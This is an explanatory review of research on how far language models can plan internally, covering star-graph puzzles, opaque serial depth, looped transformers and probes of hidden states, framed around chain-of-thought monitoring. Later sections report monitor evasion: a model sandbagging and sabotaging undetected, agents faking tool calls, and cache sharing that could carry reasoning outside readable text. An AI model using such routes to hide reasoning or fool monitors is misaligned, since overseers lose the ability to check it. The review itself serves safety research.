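The simplest of these puzzles is the star graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In a star graph, several branches of equal length leave one central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the center and a target, which lies at the end of one branch. The model must respond with only the first node on the branch that leads to the target.

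### An example with three branches

Suppose node 5 is the center, and three branches of three nodes each leave it:

- 5 – 2 – 9 – 4
- 5 – 7 – 1 – 8
- 5 – 3 – 6 – 0

The model gets this list instead of the layout: "9 4, 5 3, 1 8, 2 9, 5 7, 6 0, 7 1, 5 2, 3 6". The center is 5 and the target is 8.

The possible answers are 2, 7 and 3, the nodes next to the center. Each appears in two edges, so counting edges doesn't help. All the branches are equally long, and the node numbers and the order of the list are random. The target appears once, next to 1, but 1 isn't directly linked to the center. A model that can't connect the edges of a branch has to guess, and will be right a third of the time.

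Tracing back from the target is easy. Node 8 is linked only to 1, the other node linked to 1 is 7, and 7 is linked to the center, so the answer is 7. There is never more than one way to continue. Working forward from the center is harder, because the model has to follow all three branches at once or try them one after another. (With only two branches, it can follow one and pick the other if the first doesn't reach the target.)

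Researchers usually count one step per edge between the center and the target, which makes this a three-step puzzle. Two lookups are enough to get from 8 to 7, and the third confirms that 7 is next to the center. Graphs whose branches have only two nodes don't test lookahead, because a single lookup gives the answer.

In a star graph, the number of steps is a search depth, since the model has to work out the whole path before choosing the first move. But the path has no forks when traced backward from the goal, so a solver can find it without comparing alternatives. In that respect, star graphs are more like multi-hop questions than chess.

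### Failure with ordinary training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to test whether ordinary training can teach a model to look ahead. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each token from the correct text before it. They trained two transformers of different sizes and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models had to write the whole path from the center to the target. They fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they were right about as often as if they had picked a branch at random, which is half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five.

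The cause is that during training, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes already in its input. To predict the 1 in the path 5, 7, 1, 8, for example, it only needs to find the edge that leads on from 7. This works for every node except the first one after the center. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. They checked that the models relied on it by supplying a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

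Once a model has learned this trick, it can learn to look ahead only from predicting the first node, and it gets no partial credit for that prediction. A model that traces only four of five steps correctly scores no better than one that guesses. If it could try ten operations at each step, five steps would allow 100,000 combinations, and only one would improve its score. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) compares this to learning parity, or working out whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Parity is notoriously hard to learn by trial and error, because knowing all the digits but one is no better than knowing none.

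The same models learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backward from the target. So the models could do every step, but ordinary training on the forward path didn't teach them to combine the steps.

### Success with a mixture of depths

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results with a six-layer transformer. They used more varied graphs, asked only for the next node on the path, and kept generating new graphs during training, 883 million in all. When the required lookahead was spread evenly from one step to 20, the model became almost perfect at every depth. A model trained on up to 12 steps also worked at 13 and 14 steps, but not beyond.

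The mixture was crucial because reaching the goal in a randomly generated graph usually requires only one or two steps of lookahead, and cases become exponentially rarer as the required lookahead increases. A model trained on such graphs was unreliable even at five steps, although its training had included some five-step cases.

Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful model handled 20 steps with six layers. For each node, the model stores a record of the other nodes that can be reached from it. If the record for node 7 includes 1 and the record for node 1 includes 8, the model can merge the two, so that the record for 7 also includes 8. Each layer merges longer stretches, so the distance covered can double from layer to layer, and five doublings cover 32 steps. A model can therefore solve a puzzle with fewer sequential operations than the puzzle has steps.

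These results don't directly contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan's. In the main experiments of Saparov and colleagues, every token could draw on every other token, whereas in an ordinary language model a token can draw only on earlier ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that Saparov and colleagues didn't test ordinary models on star graphs. As the graphs grew larger, fewer of their training runs succeeded, and making the model bigger didn't help.

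### The depth ceiling

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) argue that the two results concern different abilities. A model trained on mixed depths can learn to solve the shallow puzzles and then extend its method one step at a time. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth to test whether it could find the method without shallow puzzles to build on. They asked the model only for the first node, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat because there are no later nodes to predict.

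They started with three-step graphs. If a model succeeded, they went back to the untrained version and trained it on four-step graphs, and continued until it failed. At each depth they tried graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. The models were:

- a small transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs;
- four open models from Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on 2,000 or 10,000 graphs;
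- OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on only 100 graphs;
- GPT-5.4, which OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune. They tested it with its reasoning switched off, both with and without three solved examples in the prompt.

Accuracy alone would be misleading, because guessing works half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. They therefore calculated a skill score, where k is the number of branches:

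skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that guesses has a skill of 0, and a perfect model has a skill of 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

A model passes the test for "latent planning capacity" at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches, it scores so far above chance that guessing would do as well less than once in 100,000 tries. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26% correct is enough.

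| Model | How it learned the task | Deepest graphs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on five steps, tested on deeper graphs | 8 steps |

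The small transformer did better than Bachmann and Nagarajan's results would suggest, but neither increasing its layers from 8 to 32 nor giving it a larger hidden state got it past three steps. Far larger models gained only one or two steps from fine-tuning, except Qwen2.5-7B, which gained none.

### Depth and breadth

Larger models handled extra branches much better than extra steps. The small transformer failed on three-step graphs with ten branches. Qwen2.5-7B solved those perfectly but did no better than chance on four-step graphs, even with two branches. Graph size can't explain this. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes, which have only 13 nodes, although it solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes, which have 31.

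Training also went differently with too many branches than with too many steps. A model usually began by learning to name any node next to the center, which is as accurate as guessing at random. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorized its training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. The small transformer never learned to name a neighbor of the center when there were ten branches, whereas with too many steps it learned that but never made the jump. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis therefore describe breadth as limited by the model's capacity and depth as limited by what training can discover.

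The jump makes the ceiling of a fine-tuned model easy to locate. Qwen2.5-32B's skill was at least 0.98 on all the four-step graphs and about zero on all the five-step ones. GPT-5.4, which had no special training, declined gradually instead:

| Average skill of GPT-5.4 | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

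When performance declines gradually, the measured ceiling depends on the threshold for passing. The threshold here is lenient, since a model can pass while getting most answers wrong. If passing required an average skill of 0.9, GPT-5.4's ceiling would be four steps even with examples.

But the test is also easy to fail with only 100 graphs. On six-step graphs with five branches, GPT-5.4 got about 38 of 100 right without examples, when guessing would give 20. That narrowly missed the cutoff, but the same accuracy on the 2,048 graphs used for the open models would have passed easily. GPT-5.4 was above chance at that depth for all five branch counts, so the five-step figure for the model without examples is probably too low.

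### How the successful models find the path

A transformer's attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured what share of the small transformer's attention to edges went to those on the correct branch at the moment it answered. If the model attended to all branches equally, this share would be one over the number of branches. The share was about that whenever the model failed, but much higher when it succeeded with three or more branches. Its earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the center, as one would expect if it was tracing the path backward.

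With two branches, the successful model still spread its attention evenly, perhaps because it could follow one branch and decide by elimination. Attention shows where a model gets information but not how it uses that information, so this is only suggestive evidence of backtracking.

The larger models' mistakes also fit backtracking. On graphs deeper than those they had trained on, the fine-tuned models often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the center. In the example above, this would mean answering 1 instead of 7. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model would make this mistake if it traced back from the target and stopped too early, but not if it guessed among the center's neighbors.

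### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model may fail on a six-step graph because it never learned a method that works, or because it can't carry out a method it has learned for that many steps. The experiments separate these causes fairly well. No model trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs did better than chance, but Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step graphs, stayed above chance up to eight steps. Evidently, it could apply a method to longer graphs than it could learn one from.

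Gradual teaching also raised the small transformer's limit. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis first trained it to write out the path from the target back to the answer, then removed the written steps one at a time until it wrote only the answer. On graphs with two branches, it solved six-step puzzles perfectly, up from its original limit of three steps. With three or more branches, it still solved puzzles of at most three steps, so difficulty discovering the strategy wasn't the only thing limiting it.

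When they could write out the backward path, all the open models learned to solve graphs of up to 20 steps, the deepest tested, within about 20 training updates. After writing each node, the model needs only one lookup to find the next, and the training data shows which lookup to do. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, because the model both gets written working space and is taught the method.

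A chain of thought removes the need for internal lookahead only if the model can write the steps in an order that makes each one easy. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained small models to find which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. Of the five models, the one that wrote out its reasoning did worst on paths longer than those in its training. It wrote its path from the starting node onward, so it had to pick the right first step before it had written anything useful. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had the same problem.

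### Training models to look ahead

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Several methods also reward it for representing what comes later, and star graphs have become a standard test of whether these methods work.

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens, using extra output layers that it doesn't need after training. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on star graphs with two branches of five nodes. With enough training data, models trained to predict one extra token solved every graph, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy.

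They also analyzed a two-layer model mathematically on the smallest case, in which the path consists of the center, one middle node and the target. The extra token to predict is then the target, which already appears in the prompt. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to attend to the target, and the second layer can then look up the node that leads there. The extra prediction rewards the first half of the backward trace separately, so the model's score can improve before it has learned the whole method.

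The benefit depends on the task. On 3-SAT puzzles, which require finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, which requires combining numbers to reach a total, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

Multi-token prediction also struggles with larger star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five branches and paths of length five, while models trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them all. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model so that its hidden state also predicts its next hidden state. It solved nearly every graph with up to seven branches. But on ordinary language tests, its average score was only slightly higher than that of a model trained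 in the usual way (59.2% compared with 58.8%).

Another approach puts information about the future into the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a model that first writes a subgoal, such as a node further along the path, and then the path itself. The model solved star graphs with two branches and paths of length ten. The subgoal is an explicit plan written in the text, so this result doesn't show that the model can look further ahead internally.

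Latent lookahead training teaches a model to look ahead without writing out its intermediate steps. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model pause before it writes a token and feed its last hidden state back in as if it were the next token. The model repeats this a set number of times and learns to predict a later token of the correct answer from each resulting state. Each state can use information from all the others, so the model can revise its choice for the next token based on its predictions for later ones. In a Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell may allow a 1 or a 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be a 3, the first has to be a 1.

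They compared this method with ordinary training and with pause tokens, a kind of filler that the model learns to use. All three models had only two layers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Questions about paths in graphs | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

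The gain on 9×9 Sudoku is large, but the gain on mazes is about six of 200 test mazes and could be chance. Part of the improvement comes from extra serial computation, since every repetition sends the hidden states through the layers again. The extra computation can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary model with 32 layers solved only 80% of the small Sudokus, while a two-layer model with 15 repetitions solved 89%. Repetition also helped less without the reward for predicting later tokens.

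The method worked much less well on existing language models. Noci and colleagues used it to fine-tune two small pretrained models on mathematics and logic problems, and overall the models did about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. They seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead at all. So far, lookahead training has clearly succeeded only in small models trained from scratch on a single kind of puzzle.

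### How far the ceiling applies

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis see their results as support for monitoring models through their chains of thought. If training rarely produces deep internal planning, models will have to write down complex plans, and people can read them.

One objection is that training on a single depth is unusually hard. Books, websites and code contain problems of many depths, so a language model's training data may well include the easy cases that help it learn a general method. The results with mixed depths show that easy cases can help in this way. However, deep problems may be rare in ordinary text. They were also rare in the random graphs on which Saparov and colleagues' model failed to learn even five steps reliably.

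Experiments on pretraining with ordinary text also suggest that internal chains are slow to develop. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a birth year when they first had to identify another person. Most models scored close to chance. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, some of which can answer questions with three or more hops.

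Star graphs are also unusual in having no local cues. Real problems often have cues that models can and do use. In the graphs that Cheng and Zhang used, the correct node tended to have fewer links leading into it, and some of their models relied heavily on this cue. The ceiling may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model does on real tasks, even if it accurately measures how far the model can trace a path.

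The figures for the strongest models are the least certain. GPT-4o's ceiling of five steps comes from fine-tuning on 100 graphs. More training might raise it, although the open models had far more examples and also hit a ceiling. GPT-5.4's seven steps is a lower bound, because fine-tuning might have increased it.

GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the best models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's lead on multi-hop questions suggests it would get past seven steps, but its weak results on Sudoku and KenKen are a reason for caution.

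## How many sequential steps a model's layers allow and use

Star graphs test how far ahead a model can look after a particular kind of training, but the architecture also sets a limit that training can't change. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. Researchers can calculate a bound on this number from the model's design before training. They can use the bound to rule out some kinds of internal planning, but not to show that a model plans.

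### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Results can't move back down through the layers, so a chain of dependent steps in a 60-layer transformer has to end by layer 60. Passing a result to a later token doesn't allow more steps, because the result arrives at the same layer or a higher one. The model can continue the chain only by writing a token.

A token carries far less information than the hidden state that produces it. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token holds at most 18 bits. The hidden state consists of 1,152 16-bit numbers, or 18,432 bits. The upper layers can still use what they computed for earlier tokens, but the bottom layers get only the token's 18 bits.

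Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, used the limit on sequential steps to argue for reading models' chains of thought. If a task needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down some intermediate results, and a person or another model can check them.

The argument doesn't cover reasoning short enough to fit in one forward pass, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether text is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is to look at how the model was trained. A model that learned to write by imitating people will probably use words in their usual senses. But reinforcement learning also rewards it for any text that helps it reach the right answer, so the more of this training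 it gets, the weaker the reason to expect readable text.

### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that a circuit of very low depth can do anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers does in one forward pass. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant as the input gets longer or grows with the logarithm of its length. With logarithmic growth, lengthening the input from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles the depth.

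Some problems, such as planning in a Markov decision process, seem to need much deeper circuits. In this kind of planning, each action leads to one of several states with known probabilities, and the planner looks for the choices with the best average result. An ordinary computer can solve this in a reasonable time, but if some widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can solve every case. In that case, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do so in one forward pass either, however much training it gets.

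This concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so it can't be used to predict the problem size at which a particular 60-layer model would start to fail. Easier cases may have shortcuts. For example, the six-layer transformer that Saparov and colleagues trained could look 20 steps ahead by merging stretches of the path. A plan can therefore have more steps than the model has layers, because the number of layers limits only the steps that the model can't combine or do in parallel.

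### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth to get figures for actual models. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through something readable. In an ordinary language model, only the tokens are readable, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

They didn't simply count layers because it's unclear what a layer is. Developers may or may not count a step that rescales the numbers, and an attention layer does more than a simple one. Instead, they break the computation into gates that either combine two numbers, for example by adding them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of a network that computes the function f is then

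Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the length of the longest path in C),

where C can be any circuit that computes f and isn't too large. Without the size limit, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would make almost any network look shallow.

A tiny network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
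- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each one can handle:

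| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text hardly affects the bound, which for the 27B model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20.

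Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically. Its results are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways to simplify the circuit. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models tend to be shallower. But the one they tested has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains much of the difference.

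### A formula for ordinary transformers

Sheffield and colleagues, in a document from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, define a variant that is easier to calculate. Each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17),

where width is the number of values in a hidden state, context is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. Each layer has four sums whose length grows with the width and one that runs over the whole text. The 17 covers a sum inside each attention head (7), the extra width of one part of the layer (2) and various single operations (8).

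In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 5,160. If the model ran its hidden states through the same 60 layers twice before writing a token, the depth would double to 10,320. Doubling the width instead would add only 240, and doubling the context only 60.

The numbers depend heavily on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues use gates that can merge several operations into one, so their figure for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the figure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The gap is much wider for GPT-3. It has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives 8,064, but *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, a LessWrong forum post, cites an estimate of only about 400 serial operations. Depths are therefore comparable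 only if the same method produced them.

A high step count also doesn't necessarily mean more room for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep by this measure, mainly because each of its 61 layers runs two long routines that rescale numbers. Together they add 12,200 steps to the count. Each routine works on just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition.

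Their rule for what counts as readable is deliberately lenient. Tokens qualify if the model first learned to use them by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers haven't since added new symbols or turned the tokens into a code for something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still qualifies. With this rule, a company can work out the depth before training, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to read the reasoning.

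By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A change of architecture could increase depth much faster. Some experimental models feed their last hidden state back in as input instead of writing a token. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times in a row, its opaque serial depth would be over five million.

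### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. The idea, also called recurrent depth, dates to at least 2018. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes several recent examples.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs through them twice, with the output of layer 22 going back into layer 1 after the first pass. This is like a 44-layer model in which layer 23 has the same weights as layer 1, layer 24 the same as layer 2, and so on. Compared with a 44-layer model without shared weights, it needs half as much memory for its layer weights but does the same amount of computation.

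Huginn, a research model from 2025, has two layers at the start, four in the middle that repeat, and two at the end. Its developers varied the number of passes through the middle layers during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Passes | Total layers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
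| Huginn | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |
| Huginn with more passes | 8, of which 4 repeat | 64 | 260 |

Repeating all the layers multiplies the opaque serial depth by the number of passes. A model that runs 32 layers twice is probably no worse for monitoring than an ordinary model with 64. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* argues that the greater worry is how easy loops are to add. A developer can train a model mostly with a few passes and then run it with many more, whereas an ordinary transformer can't gain layers after training.

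An extra pass isn't always worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought small gains but made training slower and less stable.

### When depth grows with the length of the text

A limit on passes per token may not limit the whole chain of reasoning, depending on what the model stores. At every layer, a transformer saves numbers computed from each token, called keys and values, for later tokens to use. A looped model normally saves a separate set for each pass, so the third pass over a new token uses the keys and values from the third pass over earlier tokens, and no information moves from a later pass back to an earlier one.

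Saving the results of every pass takes a lot of memory, so Huginn's developers describe a way to reuse the space. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* explains the side effect. Suppose a model makes ten passes over each token but has room to save the results of only five. The sixth pass overwrites what the first one saved, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, its first pass reads the previous token's sixth-pass result where the first-pass result should be, so a result from a late pass reaches an early one without going through text.

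Each new token can therefore make the chain five passes longer. Over 100 tokens, the chain could reach about 500 passes, although no token gets more than ten. Even meaningless filler tokens could lengthen the chain, which they can't do in an ordinary transformer.

It isn't clear that a model would learn to reason in this way. The saved results might also be less useful when they come from the wrong pass. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing saved states between passes, the model needed half the memory but performed worse. They released the version that keeps the passes separate.

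### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) presents this as fact in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*. Raschka thinks it's highly likely but stresses that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The training section of OpenAI's system card doesn't describe the architecture.

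OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would amount to confirmation that OpenAI uses looping, but Pachocki's statement, as Raschka reproduces it, doesn't mention loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* attributes the claim about limits to The Information's article.

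If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,160, like the 60-layer example, Pachocki's statement would put Astra between 2,580 and 10,320. A model that ran the same layers twice would just fit in that range, as would an ordinary model with twice as many layers. One guess, from the LessWrong post, is that Astra makes three or four passes through a smaller set of layers.

The statement leaves several things open:

- OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth or explained how it counts depth.
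- The figure could apply to one token or to a whole response. If Astra shares saved states between passes, these could be very different, though there is no evidence that it does.
- OpenAI may have trained Astra to use more passes than it currently allows.
- GPT-4 may be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's other recent models could be somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra might be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

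The uncertainty matters because Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text and suggests that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Such a limit would be expected if long reasoning still has to be written down.

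OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to causes other than architecture. Tomek Korbak, who now works there, attributes it to more intelligent models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes: models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter when they don't write out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the public evidence also fits a deeper architecture. These explanations are compatible, since extra depth is one way a model could get smarter without written reasoning.

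Nobody knows how much hidden reasoning a model would need to escape oversight. The estimate in the LessWrong post fell after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and some of them faked tool calls. A model might need only enough hidden reasoning to think of faking tool calls, because it could then do the rest of its thinking in the fake calls, where nobody looks. A depth limit that prevents elaborate secret planning might therefore still allow this first step.

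Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to publish which architectures they think would weaken monitoring, what tests could show otherwise, and how they would trade performance against monitorability. It suggests opaque serial depth as the basic measure.

### How much of the depth models use

Models often fail at far fewer steps than their layers allow. On star graphs, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B managed at most eight steps with its 64 layers, and giving a small transformer more layers didn't help. Those models evidently lacked a method for using the extra layers.

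The order of the layers may also be a constraint. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights. If a model needs a fact stored in the weights of layer 20 but the need only arises at layer 40, it can't retrieve the fact until the next forward pass. Looping would let it run layer 20 again. This is consistent with an experiment Raschka describes from *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper, in which looping hardly changed how much information models could store but improved their performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

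Researchers can find when a model settles on a prediction by translating the hidden state at each layer into a next token and finding the layer after which that token stops changing. If this happens at layer 20 of a 60-layer model, the other 40 layers may still do something useful, such as preparing information for later words. A late change isn't proof of planning, because the model may just be choosing between two synonyms.

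This measure works best with looped models trained with a varying number of passes, since they learn to produce a usable token after each one. The middle layers of an ordinary transformer aren't trained to do this, so translating their states can be misleading. One commenter on the LessWrong post tried the measure on Ouro, a looped model that makes four passes. For more than 95% of tokens, the output was the same after every pass, and many of the other tokens changed only the phrasing. This was an informal check of a small model, but it suggests that most words in ordinary text need little depth.

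Huginn benefits from more passes through its loop on harder tasks. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short description, stopped improving much after about eight passes. Its scores on grade-school mathematics problems and short programming tasks kept improving with more passes. Huginn can also end the loop automatically once two passes in a row give nearly the same prediction.

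Astra could handle seven times as many updates as GPT-4 in the original LatentMathBench, partly through shortcuts, although OpenAI says it is at most twice as deep. The benchmark's author concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing out its steps. GPT-4 may have left much of its depth unused, or Astra may be deeper than OpenAI's statement suggests.

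The LessWrong post cites research on open models in which the no-CoT time horizon doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, a model would need about 2.3 times as many layers as Sol to match Astra's horizon on contest mathematics, which is within the range that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But the estimate is rough, and the post warns that several other factors could have influenced it. The post also predicts that repeated layers help less than new ones, so better training probably contributes to Astra's lead as well.

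## Reading future words from a model's internal states

A model with enough layers to look ahead may not do so. To test this, researchers can save its hidden states partway through a text and train a probe to predict from them what the model will write later. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain some information about the later text. But the model may not use that information, and it may not have planned anything.

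### How to train and test a probe

Suppose researchers want to predict the word eight tokens ahead. They have the model write many texts, save the hidden state at each token from one layer, and pair it with the token the model wrote eight places later. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and converts the result into a probability for every token:

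p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b but leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new texts and usually repeat the process for other layers and distances.

The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because always guessing "the" is sometimes right. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared linear probes with a baseline that uses only how common each token is. On ordinary text from three open models, the probes got worse as they predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens they were no better than the baseline. They did far better on rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, a probe could often predict the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average.

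A powerful probe may also learn to do the task by itself. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training the probe on a control task with random labels. The model can't have represented these labels, so any success comes from the probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 90% on the real task and 85% on the control, its selectivity would be only five points, and the 90% would be poor evidence about the model.

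To support a claim about planning, the probe should also outperform a predictor given the same text but not the hidden states. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", such a predictor could guess that the second will end in "night".

### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving a trace

In an early study, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, they took the hidden state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would continue with "New York City". With a prompt optimized for this purpose, the model predicted the token after next correctly about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that uses only pairs of neighboring tokens.

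The test was fairly easy. It included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the model could read the tokens in between, such as "New" when it predicted "York". The method also worked best where the text was most predictable, with 95% accuracy when GPT-J was over 90% confident of the next token but 26% when GPT-J was less than 30% confident.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token also represents later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the computation that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model that represents New York in order to write "New" can use the same representation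 to write "York".

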